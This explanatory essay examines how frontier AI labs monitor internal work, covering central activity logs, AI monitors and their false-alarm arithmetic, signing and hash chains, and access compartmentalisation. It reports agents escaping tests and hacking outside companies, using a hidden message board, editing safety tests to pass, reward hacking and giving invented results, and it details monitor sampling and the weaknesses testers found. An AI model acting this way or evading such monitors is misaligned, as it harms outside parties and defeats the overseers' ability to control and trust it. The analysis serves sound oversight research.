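# How AI laboratories monitor their own work and let staff report on one another

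## What needs checking inside an AI laboratory, and who can check it?

Frontier developers, also called laboratories or labs, are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Internal oversight is whatever lets a lab's staff, managers and directors find out what their colleagues are doing and stop what looks unsafe. It includes logs, access rules, approval steps, routes for complaints and the routine reading of one another's code. Internal transparency is how much people can see of other parts of their own company. Peer monitoring is checking done by colleagues rather than managers.

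Internal monitoring and staff reporting matter more at an AI lab than at most companies because the strongest models exist inside the labs for weeks or months before anyone else can use them. During that time, most of the people who could notice that something is wrong work at the lab.

### Who does the work

Research and training teams build the models. They choose the data, train the models on large clusters of chips, and then improve them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever scored well. Safety teams test for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour. Security teams try to stop thieves from copying the weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Executives decide what to train, when to release it and how long testing may take, and a board of directors supervises them, at least formally. This arrangement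 creates friction, because a safety team with a worrying test result is asking a training team to miss its launch date.

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision, now do a large share of the work. Anthropic's chief executive has put the share of internal code that AI generates at about 90%, according to Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had access in early 2026 to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents finishing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, at least where the results are easy to check, but doing much worse at tasks that need strategic judgement. By autumn, METR tentatively attributed about 80% of a recent speed-up in Anthropic's model development to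 AI assistance, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks.

People at AI laboratories increasingly supervise work they did not do. The word "insider" normally means anyone with authorised access to a company's systems, including contractors and executives, but this change has widened it to include AI systems. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap refers to insiders "both human and AI", and Anthropic wants to search its development records for worrying behaviour by either.

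### Harm before release

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that built it. It differs from development in that the system is already doing useful work. OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before release, and its Voice Engine for more than a year. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a METR chart to calculate that in 2026 the Anthropic models most employees could use were, on average, about five points ahead of the company's public models on the chart's capability index.

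*AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* compares AI companies to a biology lab testing new pathogens, where a lapse in containment reaches people who never entered the building. In many other industries, an unreleased product cannot hurt outsiders. A carmaker, for example, can drive a faulty prototype around its own campus without endangering anyone on a public street. The biology lab is the better comparison because AI companies use their models to write security-critical code and analyse the results of safety tests, so a model may be helping to build the safeguards meant to contain it.

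Models in internal use also tend to have fewer restraints and wider permissions. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request and which labs keep for research because refusals get in the way. An internal system may read the company's private code, change experimental code and launch training runs, none of which a public chatbot can do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) uses the term "privileged tasks" for work that shapes a lab's own development, such as generating training data, evaluating models or maintaining core infrastructure. Errors in this work can carry over into the next model.

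In April 2025, Stix and colleagues suggested that safeguards might be weaker on models used inside a laboratory than on public versions. They called the point speculative because outsiders could not check it, but it is much less speculative now. In July 2026 it emerged that OpenAI models had escaped an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said that it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards for that test. Anthropic said that its Claude models were running without the monitoring that covers public versions when they hacked three companies during testing. Both statements appear in *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026).

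Testers have a decent reason to switch safeguards off, because they learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. But safety then depends on the containment and on whoever is watching. The legal research group LawAI points out that, in the Hugging Face case, an uninvolved company was harmed before OpenAI had finished its internal testing.

Holding a model back from the public does not remove the problem either. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe a debate at both companies over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If labs do reserve models for internal use, nearly all the checking will fall to the people inside.

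### Why outsiders learn late

Outsiders can learn about a released model from users' complaints, researchers' tests and competitors' analysis. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use produces no such evidence, so regulators cannot tell which systems exist, what they can do or whether a company follows its own safety rules unless the company chooses to tell them. By contrast, the US nuclear regulator has inspectors on site at power plants with real-time access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial protocols before testing begins.

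Recent laws narrow the gap a little. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both address internal use and call for quarterly summaries of it, though both leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report an incident, and RAISE gives them 72 hours. As Kwon and Casper read them, neither law provides an independent way to verify what a company reports. The deadlines also don't help with incidents that nobody inside the company has noticed.

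Beyond those duties, disclosure has been voluntary. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) says that OpenAI seems to have known for many months before the public did that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki as a message board. Platformer notes that OpenAI had no obligation to publish as much as it did about the Hugging Face break-in. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had OpenAI's consent, and that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate it.

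Kwon and Casper call the problem circular because oversight needs information that only oversight could compel. Employees are the obvious way out, since they already have the logs, sit in the meetings, and know which tests somebody skipped. Their access is a very strong argument for checks inside the company, but they also have reasons not to challenge it. They may own shares, they like their colleagues, and their careers depend on the executives they might have to challenge. Some of the staff who feared that executives would put profit before safety told Mills, a reporter, which suggests limited confidence in the internal routes.

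### Four things to catch

The problems differ in who causes them and whether that person is hiding something, so a check that works well on one can be useless on another.

Careless practice under time pressure is probably the most common problem to check for. Someone who means no harm leaves a permission open, or dismisses a bad result as noise, because a launch is close. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that running with cyber safeguards off and doing too little red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) was "potentially a factor" in some of the 2026 incidents, though Chan named no particular one. Stix and colleagues give a reason to expect more carelessness with internal systems than with public products: a company's reputation depends on the product customers see, so it has less incentive to invest in the safety of internal systems, and staff may find out what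 a model can do only by using it. Careless people aren't hiding anything, so a colleague can often spot the lapse and get it fixed by mentioning it. A shortcut that a whole team is used to is harder to change, even after a warning. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* refers to media reports that OpenAI had received a warning about its training approach.

Labs also need to be checked for breaches of their own safety policies. They publish commitments to run certain tests and apply certain safeguards as their models improve. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. An outsider could not tell whether a run had gone ahead without it.

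Many cases will be less clear-cut than a missing document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is far from a finding that Anthropic broke its policy. Still, Anthropic's own staff were the first who had to judge whether the models had crossed the threshold.

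Deliberate misuse or theft by an insider calls for a different sort of check. Stix and colleagues imagine a rogue employee who uses an internal model for private ends, or who tampers with training data so that successive generations of models are secretly loyal to that employee. An insider might also copy the weights. Security measures that keep outsiders out do little against someone whose job requires access, and a careful thief behaves normally in front of colleagues. Logs therefore help more than conversation does, as does multi-party authorisation, which requires two or more people to approve a sensitive action. The insider may also be very senior, and an executive can sometimes rewrite rules meant to bind everyone. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* lists concentration of power within labs among the concerns.

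Misbehaviour by AI agents becomes a human oversight problem when staff miss or tolerate it. The Decoder reports that METR has listed 44 incidents in which agents built by the big labs did things their users had not wanted, escaped from a test environment or presented invented results as real. METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely acted deceptively or overreached to complete them or appear to, but it knew of no agent outside artificial scenarios that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust. METR expected agents to become capable of more robust rogue deployments within months.

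An agent that sometimes cheats but finishes everything else overnight is still extremely useful, so its user has every reason to rerun the task without reporting the cheating. Agents also produce more than anyone can read. Labs therefore use AI monitors, which are models that read records of activity and flag what a person should look at. In METR's spring assessment, the monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and a determined tester could disable or fool them.

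### Who can watch whom

Colleagues see the most of one another's work. An engineer who reviews a change to the training code knows what such changes normally look like and will notice an unusual permission that an auditor would miss. But people on the same team share deadlines and blind spots, and they see only what their access allows. Many labs deliberately restrict that access on a need-to-know basis.

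Monitoring research teams is part of safety staff's job, which removes some of the awkwardness. Their weakness is limited authority, since a safety team that can test a model but cannot delay it can only advise. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues for an audit team that is further removed from the work and examines how the organisation manages its risks as well as how a given model scores. It notes that external assurance still leaves out most of the risk from internal use before release.

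Staff can also check on leaders if leaders give them enough information. Anthropic shares the unredacted version of its roadmap with all full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its directors, so an employee can compare what executives promised with what the company is doing. Anthropic's voluntary commitments also include an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its main safety policy. A reporting channel of this kind is a defined way to reach someone who must respond. Staff are still in a weaker position than leaders, because leaders also watch them and can dismiss them.

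Outside reviewers are independent but lack nearly everything else they need to check a laboratory's work, and even those with unusual access rely on insiders to supply data and answer questions. METR spent 11 weeks on its autumn study of Anthropic, using internal performance data, staff surveys and interviews with roughly 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company then redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. In the spring exercise, any of the four companies could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it.

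### From seeing to acting

No matter who does it, monitoring makes people safer only if someone sees the problem, someone reports it, someone with authority hears the report, and something changes as a result.

Suppose a lab forbids its agents to alter the tests used to judge their own work. One night, nine days before a training team's deadline, an agent that cannot get a model through a safety test edits the test to skip the hard cases, and the dashboard shows a pass. The next morning, an engineer scrolling through the change log notices the edit and tells the head of safety, who has the power to hold the model and does. The team restores the test, the model fails it, and the team fixes the model.

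If the engineer never opens the log, or lacks permission to see that part of it, even an excellent reporting channel goes unused. She might also see the edit but say nothing, because she assumes someone has already raised it or doesn't want to make the team miss its deadline. Or she might tell her team lead, who is sympathetic but cannot stop anything, and who passes the matter upward as a flaky test, now resolved. A report then exists, but nobody with authority has heard about the real problem. Finally, the head of safety might hear all of it, agree, and open a ticket, but let the launch go ahead on the grounds that the fix can wait. The company then releases the flawed model even though the first three steps worked.

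A failure like that last one happened at OpenAI. In its own account of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said that an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and that testing continued, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

The least reliable step limits how often problems get fixed. As a rough example, suppose each of the four steps works 80% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a problem gets fixed is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A perfect AI monitor would make the first step work every time, but would raise the total only to 51%. If one step works only 10% of the time, no improvement to the other three can raise the total above 10%. Real steps are not independent, and the dependence probably makes things worse. An engineer who has seen two reports go unanswered is unlikely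 to file a third, and a head of safety who has investigated forty false alarms will read the next report more slowly.

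## How would a company-wide record of AI development work?

The engineer who noticed the edited safety test found it by chance while scrolling through a log. A central activity record is a single company-wide log of training runs, code changes, model use and similar work. It would allow a systematic search for such problems. Anthropic has publicly set a goal of building one by January 1, 2027.

Anthropic wants to move toward what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, with "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities". AI would analyse these records for security threats and for concerning behaviour by human and AI insiders. Anthropic wants to prevent theft and sabotage of its models, keep training in line with Claude's Constitution (the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave), and make sure that no employee, outside attacker or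 AI model has manipulated the training.

Manipulated training is probably the hardest of these to catch without a central record, because the evidence is scattered. A poisoned dataset might leave behind a file upload, an approved code change and, weeks later, an odd test result. These would be in systems run by three different teams, and each entry would look ordinary to the team that saw it.

As of Anthropic's latest update, on October 19, 2026, the goal was still open and its deadline had not changed. The update reports progress on several other goals but has no entry for this one. The goal's wording is also loose, since "moving toward" and "critical" are both open to interpretation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, describes such goals as "not hard commitments" but as public targets on which the company will grade itself, so the only penalty for missing the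 deadline would be embarrassment. A delay might still matter, because Anthropic thinks it plausible that AI could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and its plan to reach "eyes on everything" by then leaves almost no spare time.

### What goes into the record

Parts of the design are public, because Anthropic has described the separate monitors it already runs. How it would join them together is inference.

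Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists automatic review of how staff use Claude Code (its coding agent), checks on pull requests (proposed changes to code), security monitoring, and whatever employees notice during ordinary work. In an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added that it logs every trajectory from reinforcement learning and most from evaluations. A trajectory is the full record of what a model read, wrote and did during one task.

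A central record would presumably also need to show who launched a training run, approved a dataset, accessed the model weights or expanded an agent's permissions. It would need shared identifiers too, so that each person, agent or model version has the same label in every system. Reviewers could then connect logs quickly, for example to trace a suspicious test result back to whoever changed the test.

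Missing entries in the record do more damage than unnecessary ones. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) summarises a case in which an agent deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster while working for an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because it has no record.

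The alarm and the record should also be independent, so that one keeps working if the other fails. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that, for 11 months, turned off both the blocking of dangerous biological content and the logging of anything the filters would have flagged. Anthropic could examine that period afterwards only because the raw transcripts had survived, which let it run a Claude model over everything the contractors had typed.

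### Protecting the record from alteration

A log offers little protection against an insider who can edit it. Anthropic acknowledges this by writing that its logs allow later investigation "absent tampering".

Anthropic has publicly described one part of such a record, the signing of model outputs. *Previous goals*, its archive of finished and retired targets, includes an April 2026 plan to build a prototype of "provable inference" by September 30. The prototype would attach a signature to a model's output, tying it to one specific set of weights. Anthropic worried that a very sophisticated attacker might alter a model after training, either to sabotage the company's work or to turn the model to the attacker's own ends. By October, a prototype was running on Anthropic's production systems and signing all internal token traffic (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write).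 Anthropic now calls the project "inference verification" because it thinks several techniques could give the same assurance.

A digital signature works roughly like a wax seal. The computer that produces the text uses a secret key to calculate a short code from it. A checker can then test whether the text and code still match, which they won't if even one character has changed.

Signatures on individual messages do not reveal that somebody has removed a message altogether. The usual remedy in computer security is a hash chain, though whether Anthropic would use one is a guess. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes unpredictably when the text changes. The log calculates the fingerprint of entry n from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

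hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

If someone alters or deletes entry 500, its fingerprint and every later one stop matching. The company also needs to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint where the log's administrators cannot change it, perhaps with the board or an outside auditor. These measures protect only what entered the log, so they would not have helped with the deleted cluster jobs.

### How AI monitors sort it

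AI monitors would read the record first. Anthropic's April update describes in some detail how the company monitors its internal agents, and the central record would probably extend that monitoring.

One monitor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reads only what the agent writes, including its reasoning. For the most commonly used agent tools, it reads every output that includes extended reasoning. Another monitor also reads the prompt, so it can compare what the agent did with what it was asked to do. It receives everything the output-only monitor flags and a 25% sample of exchanges in which agents using the common tools take an action, and it samples other traffic at much lower rates. An agent's session usually contains many actions, so the chance of sampling at least one of them is well above 25%. For a session with ten actions, it is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%.

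The prompt-reading monitor flags about 1% of ordinary internal traffic. A further stage removes 95% of those flags by filtering out common kinds of false alarm, and summarises the rest. Researchers who specialise in controlling untrustworthy AI then read around 50 trajectories a week.

Anthropic tested an earlier version of its monitor, which gave its verdict immediately, and the current one, which reasons before answering. The current version caught 100% of invented transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour, up from 92%. It also flagged 1% of ordinary traffic, up from 0.3%, so the next stage has about three times as many flags to handle.

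The evidence on that next stage is thin. Anthropic added five transcripts from an internal exercise to a day's traffic, and the filter passed four of them on to researchers. That is encouraging, but with only five cases the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to above 99%. The filter also prioritises the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. It held back two real cases in which Claude had inadvertently mass-deleted cluster jobs. The monitor had flagged both, and Anthropic would have liked to see them.

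### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a lab's people and agents run 1,000,000 sessions a week, 10 of which are concerning. A monitor catches 90% of the concerning sessions, or 9, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,990, or about 1,000. Reviewers therefore receive about 1,009 flags a week, fewer than one in a hundred of which point to a concerning session. If each flag takes ten minutes to review, the work takes about 168 hours a week, or a little over four people working full time.

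The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate and hardly at all on the catch rate. A perfect catch rate would add one real case and ten minutes of work. A false-alarm rate of 1%, close to the share of traffic that Anthropic's monitor flags, would require more than forty reviewers.

| Illustrative monitor | Flags a week | Real cases among them | Real cases missed | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
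| 90% caught, 0.1% false alarms | 1,009 | 9 | 1 | 168 |
| 90% caught, 1% false alarms | 10,009 | 9 | 1 | 1,668 |
| 90% caught, 0.1% false alarms, then a filter | about 57 | about 7 | about 3 | about 10 |

The filter in the last row removes 95% of the false flags and keeps four in five of the real ones, roughly in line with Anthropic's figures. It saves nearly 160 hours a week and loses about two real cases. That is a good trade if the lost cases are agents cutting corners, since an agent that does so once will probably do it again, but a terrible one if either case is an employee copying the weights. A sensible design would therefore apply a strict filter to flags for ordinary misbehaviour and send anything resembling theft or sabotage to a person, even when the flag is probably false.

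### Who reviews a flag, and who hears about it

When Anthropic's researchers find strange behaviour by an agent, they report it on Slack, the company's internal chat system, and staff decide how much effort it deserves. Major problems may get a task force. Staff are less likely to investigate rare failures that have no clear path to a serious incident. People do most of this work, some of it in person, which makes it harder for a misbehaving model to interfere. Anthropic says it has not measured how well the follow-up works. It expects investigators to catch blatant misbehaviour but thinks they may miss subtler kinds.

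Reviewers can also dismiss real problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing training environments (the simulated tasks in which models learn by reinforcement) faster than it could vet them, and had a growing backlog of flagged environments awaiting human review. Reviewers sometimes dismissed true flags as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. In April, Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of those in production use for various faults, and reinstated them only once they were fixed. It is now tightening the rules for dismissing a flag.

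This failure is unsurprising, because a reviewer in the unfiltered example sees about 111 false alarms for every real case and would be right nearly every time by clicking "dismiss". A central record could help by logging each dismissal with the reviewer's name and reason, so that someone else can re-examine a sample. Anthropic has not announced such a log, though it would take little effort to add.

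These published steps concern AI agents. Flags on people need different handling, and how that would work is almost entirely inference. If a monitor notices an engineer downloading far more data than usual, posting the flag on the company chat would be unfair if the engineer is innocent and would warn them if they are not. The flag would presumably go to a few people in security, who would involve lawyers or personnel staff before anyone confronts the engineer. A flag on an executive would have to go to someone the executive does not manage. The company would also need firm limits on who may search the record and why, because a log of everything could expose a colleague who had raised a concern in confidence. Constant surveillance is also stressful, even for people with nothing to hide.

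### Reviewing afterwards or stopping the action

Most of the monitoring described so far happens after the event, which works when somebody can undo the damage. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic rolled back three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task. Monitoring after the event doesn't work for damage that nobody can undo, such as the theft of a model's weights.

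Anthropic argues that later review is still strong protection because a model inclined to cause harm would probably try more than once, giving the monitors several chances to catch it. It supports this with a calculation. If a model misbehaves with probability p at each of n opportunities, the chance of exactly one act is highest when p is 1/n. That chance is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, which approaches 37% as n grows. The other 63% of the time, the model misbehaves either never or at least twice.

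That 63% is less reassuring than it sounds because it includes the cases in which the model does nothing, about 37% of the total for large n. The model acts at least twice in the other 26% or so. When it does act, it acts only once roughly 58% of the time. Anthropic reasonably adds that a model is unlikely to tune its behaviour so precisely, but the calculation gives little reason to rely on later review for harm that takes a single step.

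After the summer's hacking incidents, Anthropic built a classifier, a model that sorts behaviour into categories, to monitor its testing environments for attempts to probe aggressively or escape and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks it before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic had previously monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it had only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has also put a similar classifier into its riskier training environments, modified to keep the model being trained from learning to evade it. For most other internal use of its frontier agents, Anthropic has extended monitoring that takes place after the event.

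A lab could not sensibly block everything its monitors flag as suspicious, because a false block interrupts somebody's work straight away, while a false alarm takes a reviewer ten minutes the next day. In the example above, a blocking monitor would stop about 1,000 legitimate sessions a week. It would also have to block or allow each action before the next ones happened, and those often show whether the action was a mistake or part of a plan. So it makes sense to block a short list of severe actions and review everything else later. For people, the closest equivalent to blocking is multi-party authorisation. Anthropic already requires two people to approve access to model weights, according to ai.rud.is, and that rule works even if nobody reads the log.

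### When a check finds nothing

Anthropic has reported two early results from work close to the "eyes on everything" goal. Signing its internal token traffic caught one fault, which Anthropic describes as an "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". A review of training data found nothing that existing checks had missed, and Anthropic no longer runs it routinely.

The glitch was harmless, but it is decent evidence that signing works, because the system detected it even though it was very rare and nobody had planted it. It is weaker evidence that signing would catch a deliberate attack, because an attacker would try to avoid breaking a signature.

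The training-data review is harder to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic committed to examining a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards, which shape a model's behaviour after its initial training on text. The aim was to find serious conflicts with the Constitution that Claude could detect. By October, Anthropic had found that the review added nothing to its existing processes, and a recent repeat on another sample flagged nothing either.

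A review could find no bad items either because the data is clean or because the sample is too small. If a random sample of n items contains no bad ones, a common rule of thumb puts the true rate below 3/n with 95% confidence. Finding none in 3,000 items is therefore consistent with a rate of up to 0.1%, or 10,000 bad items in a set of 10 million. If the review detects only half of the bad items in its sample, the limit doubles to 20,000. Anthropic's update does not give the sample size or the share of bad items that the review detects.

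If a review finds nothing new, its overlap with existing checks could be more informative than that result alone. Ecologists estimate the size of a fish population by marking some fish and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. The same method works for faults. If one check finds 40 and another finds 10, all of them among the 40, the estimated total is 40 × 10 / 10, or 40, which suggests that the larger check found everything. But the estimate assumes that the two checks miss different things. A review that uses Claude to look for problems Claude can recognise may well share blind spots with other automated checks, which would make the estimate too low.

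A more reliable way to interpret a review that reports no problems is to plant known ones and count how many it finds, as Anthropic did with its five transcripts. If the training-data review had found most of a few hundred planted conflicts, dropping it as redundant would be easy to defend. Without such a test, running it occasionally is a fair compromise, and the re-run suggests that Anthropic may be doing roughly that.

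An absence of reported problems has misled Anthropic before. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) takes one of the company's arguments to be that its monitoring would have revealed models going badly wrong. He objects that nobody at Anthropic noticed Claude hacking real websites during evaluations until events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review. The office of US Rep. Casar wrote in a letter that the review covered 141,006 evaluation runs, and asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents it had found were the only ones. The transcripts existed, but nobody had looked for the right thing in them.

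### OpenAI's monitor, and what labs should disclose

OpenAI has published an account of a similar system for its internal coding agents. The trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system monitored tens of millions of trajectories over five months. No real conversation triggered the highest level of alert, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as sustained scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, many of them because staff were testing the system. Two specialist teams, one for safety oversight and one for security incidents, reviewed these conversations. OpenAI wants the monitor to run faster so that it can eventually check actions before agents take them.

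A thousand alerts in five months is about 46 a week, close to the 50 or so trajectories that Anthropic's researchers read. The two companies count different things, so this may be a coincidence. Or each may have set its threshold to flag roughly as many cases as a small team can review, in which case the number of alerts is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave.

OpenAI also says that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, along with others they may have missed. This is a useful test, but employees can only report what they see, and behaviour that is obvious to a colleague is probably obvious to a monitor too. The result is therefore weak evidence about misbehaviour that neither would notice. Figures for coding agents are also weak evidence about models in other settings, such as the internal test in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face.

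Two papers from 2026 set out what companies should disclose about such systems. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that labs report what their monitors look for, how often they run and who reviews the output. Labs would also report the share of known bad behaviour that an AI monitor flags and its rate of false alarms, both of which are needed for the calculation above. For human insiders, they would report whether they log all interactions with their internal models and whether they search those logs for unusual patterns. The answers about people would go in a confidential annex for regulators, because a public description of the defences could guide a malicious employee.

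*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* asks for less detail. It recommends that labs first disclose which behaviours they monitor and how they plan to respond, what safeguards they apply, how their internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. The last figure would be especially useful for judging a central record, because it shows how much of the most sensitive work depends on monitors alone.

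By these standards, Anthropic has disclosed a good deal about how it monitors its agents but very little about how it would monitor its people. If Delaney and colleagues are right about the annex, Anthropic is justified in withholding some of this information. But without it, the public cannot judge the half of "eyes on everything" that concerns employees and executives.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* accepts that outsiders can rarely verify such reports, but argues that companies have only weak incentives to mislead because regulators can later use their published statements against them. That seems optimistic, at least for catch rates, which a company can raise by choosing easier tests. Outside testing addresses the problem more directly. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring pipeline and found several vulnerabilities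 that were new to the company, though none as severe as those it already knew about. Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

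## How many people should see sensitive work?

A searchable record of everything a lab does would be very useful to safety reviewers and at least as useful to spies. The same is true of open code repositories, shared documents and chat channels that anyone can join. Each additional person with access might notice an unsafe practice, but might also leak a secret or have their password stolen.

Security teams usually let each person see only what their own task requires, a practice called need-to-know access or compartmentalisation. This limits how much information can leak through one thief, careless talker or compromised account. It can also keep colleagues from learning of an unsafe practice they would have objected to.

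### The case for restricting access

Much of the public guidance on protecting AI models comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The report focuses on weights because a thief who gets them avoids nearly all the cost of building a model. Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million to train, by one estimate, while running a stolen model of that era would have cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

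Access to a model's weights is fairly easy to restrict. The weights fill terabytes of storage, so a lab has a decent chance of noticing or blocking a copy. Most people who use a model don't need the file itself, because they can send questions through an interface that resists copying. RAND urged labs to immediately reduce the number of people authorised to access the weights. This does little to weaken oversight, since people don't find unsafe practices by reading the raw numbers.

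Ideas are much harder to protect. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, the structure that the weights fill in, and many more people need to know it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, covers the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Some of them can be explained in a short conversation. The report lists 44 ways to steal them, and the experts RAND consulted thought that even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could feasibly use several, including exposed passwords and talkative former employees.

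The report's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which gets stricter over five security levels, each designed to stop a more capable attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with one request. Dr. Chen, a fictional researcher who chooses training data, wants to know how a secret and unusually cheap training recipe depends on the data. With no restrictions, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the recipe team's lead gives her a summary instead. At level 3, software enforces the boundary between the two teams, and a monitoring system raises an alert because the teams have never exchanged material before. Level 4 requires two people to approve the transfer. At level 5, Dr. Chen does not even know who works on the recipe, and someone carries the summary by hand on a storage device.

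Each step makes theft harder, but also makes Dr. Chen less likely to notice a problem with the recipe. If the recipe relies on training tasks that reward the model for cheating, she could have seen that in the pasted version, but she probably wouldn't see it in the summary, because the team was only answering her question about data.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about measures that slow research or strain a company's culture. Both sides mostly accepted that security was needed and that strong security had drawbacks, but they disagreed about whether protecting a particular secret justified them. Only one of the 20 workshop participants had expertise in AI safety, compared with four in security engineering and four in security leadership. The report is therefore good evidence about how secrets leak, but much weaker evidence about how restricting access to sensitive work affects safety.

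### What people outside the project miss

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, from the safety organisation Apollo Research, considers how the same choice affects oversight. A lab might give a new internal model to the whole company, to selected teams, or to a handful of people such as its executives. Stix and colleagues think limiting it to selected teams reduces some risks but may make it harder to see what the model can do and what people use it for. They expect "little to no meaningful oversight" if only a handful of people have access and all are bound by strong confidentiality agreements.

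They still recommend need-to-know access, with permissions narrowing as models become more capable. Security researchers might get full access, while product and sales staff get little or none. They quote Google DeepMind researchers, who argue similarly that restricting a model to vetted users and uses reduces the "surface area of dangerous capabilities".

To make up for the lost visibility, Stix and colleagues propose "targeted transparency", giving particular documents to particular recipients. Staff allowed to use an internal model would receive the rules on who may use it and for what, along with a system card, which describes the model's abilities and the safety work done on it. Where national security is at stake, a government agency would also get the results of dangerous-capability tests, the company's oversight rules and its emergency plans, and might be able to veto some decisions.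 The public would get only an outline, partly to avoid encouraging a race. An oversight board would make sure that the documents reached the right people.

This approach is sensible because someone can learn that a model failed a test without learning how to build the model. But the proposal guarantees the card only to staff who already have access. A safety researcher on another project, who might well object, could get nothing. Sending the card to all safety staff would fix this with little downside, as long as the card left out technical secrets.

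Employees of an AI company don't have access to all its secrets. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck, who works at the safety organisation Redwood Research and often talks to lab staff, guesses that a job at a frontier lab would be about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Company staff whom Buck asked gave a similar median answer. Buck thinks a technical employee closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive. The rest stays hidden because labs share some information only with certain staff.

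Buck ranks technical advances in architecture and algorithms as the least important kind of inside knowledge, and thinks that none of the publicly known changes in architecture since GPT-1 in 2018 matter for understanding whether models will behave as intended. The most important kind is knowledge of how companies train models to behave well, which problems come up and how staff deal with them. It would also help to know how people at a company react to evidence that a model is misbehaving, which isn't exactly secret but is hard for outsiders to find out.

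If Buck is right, security and oversight conflict less than they seem to. A colleague checking for unsafe work mostly needs test results, known problems and a record of who decided what. A lab could share these quite widely while restricting access to the tricks that make training cheaper, which are what a thief mostly wants.

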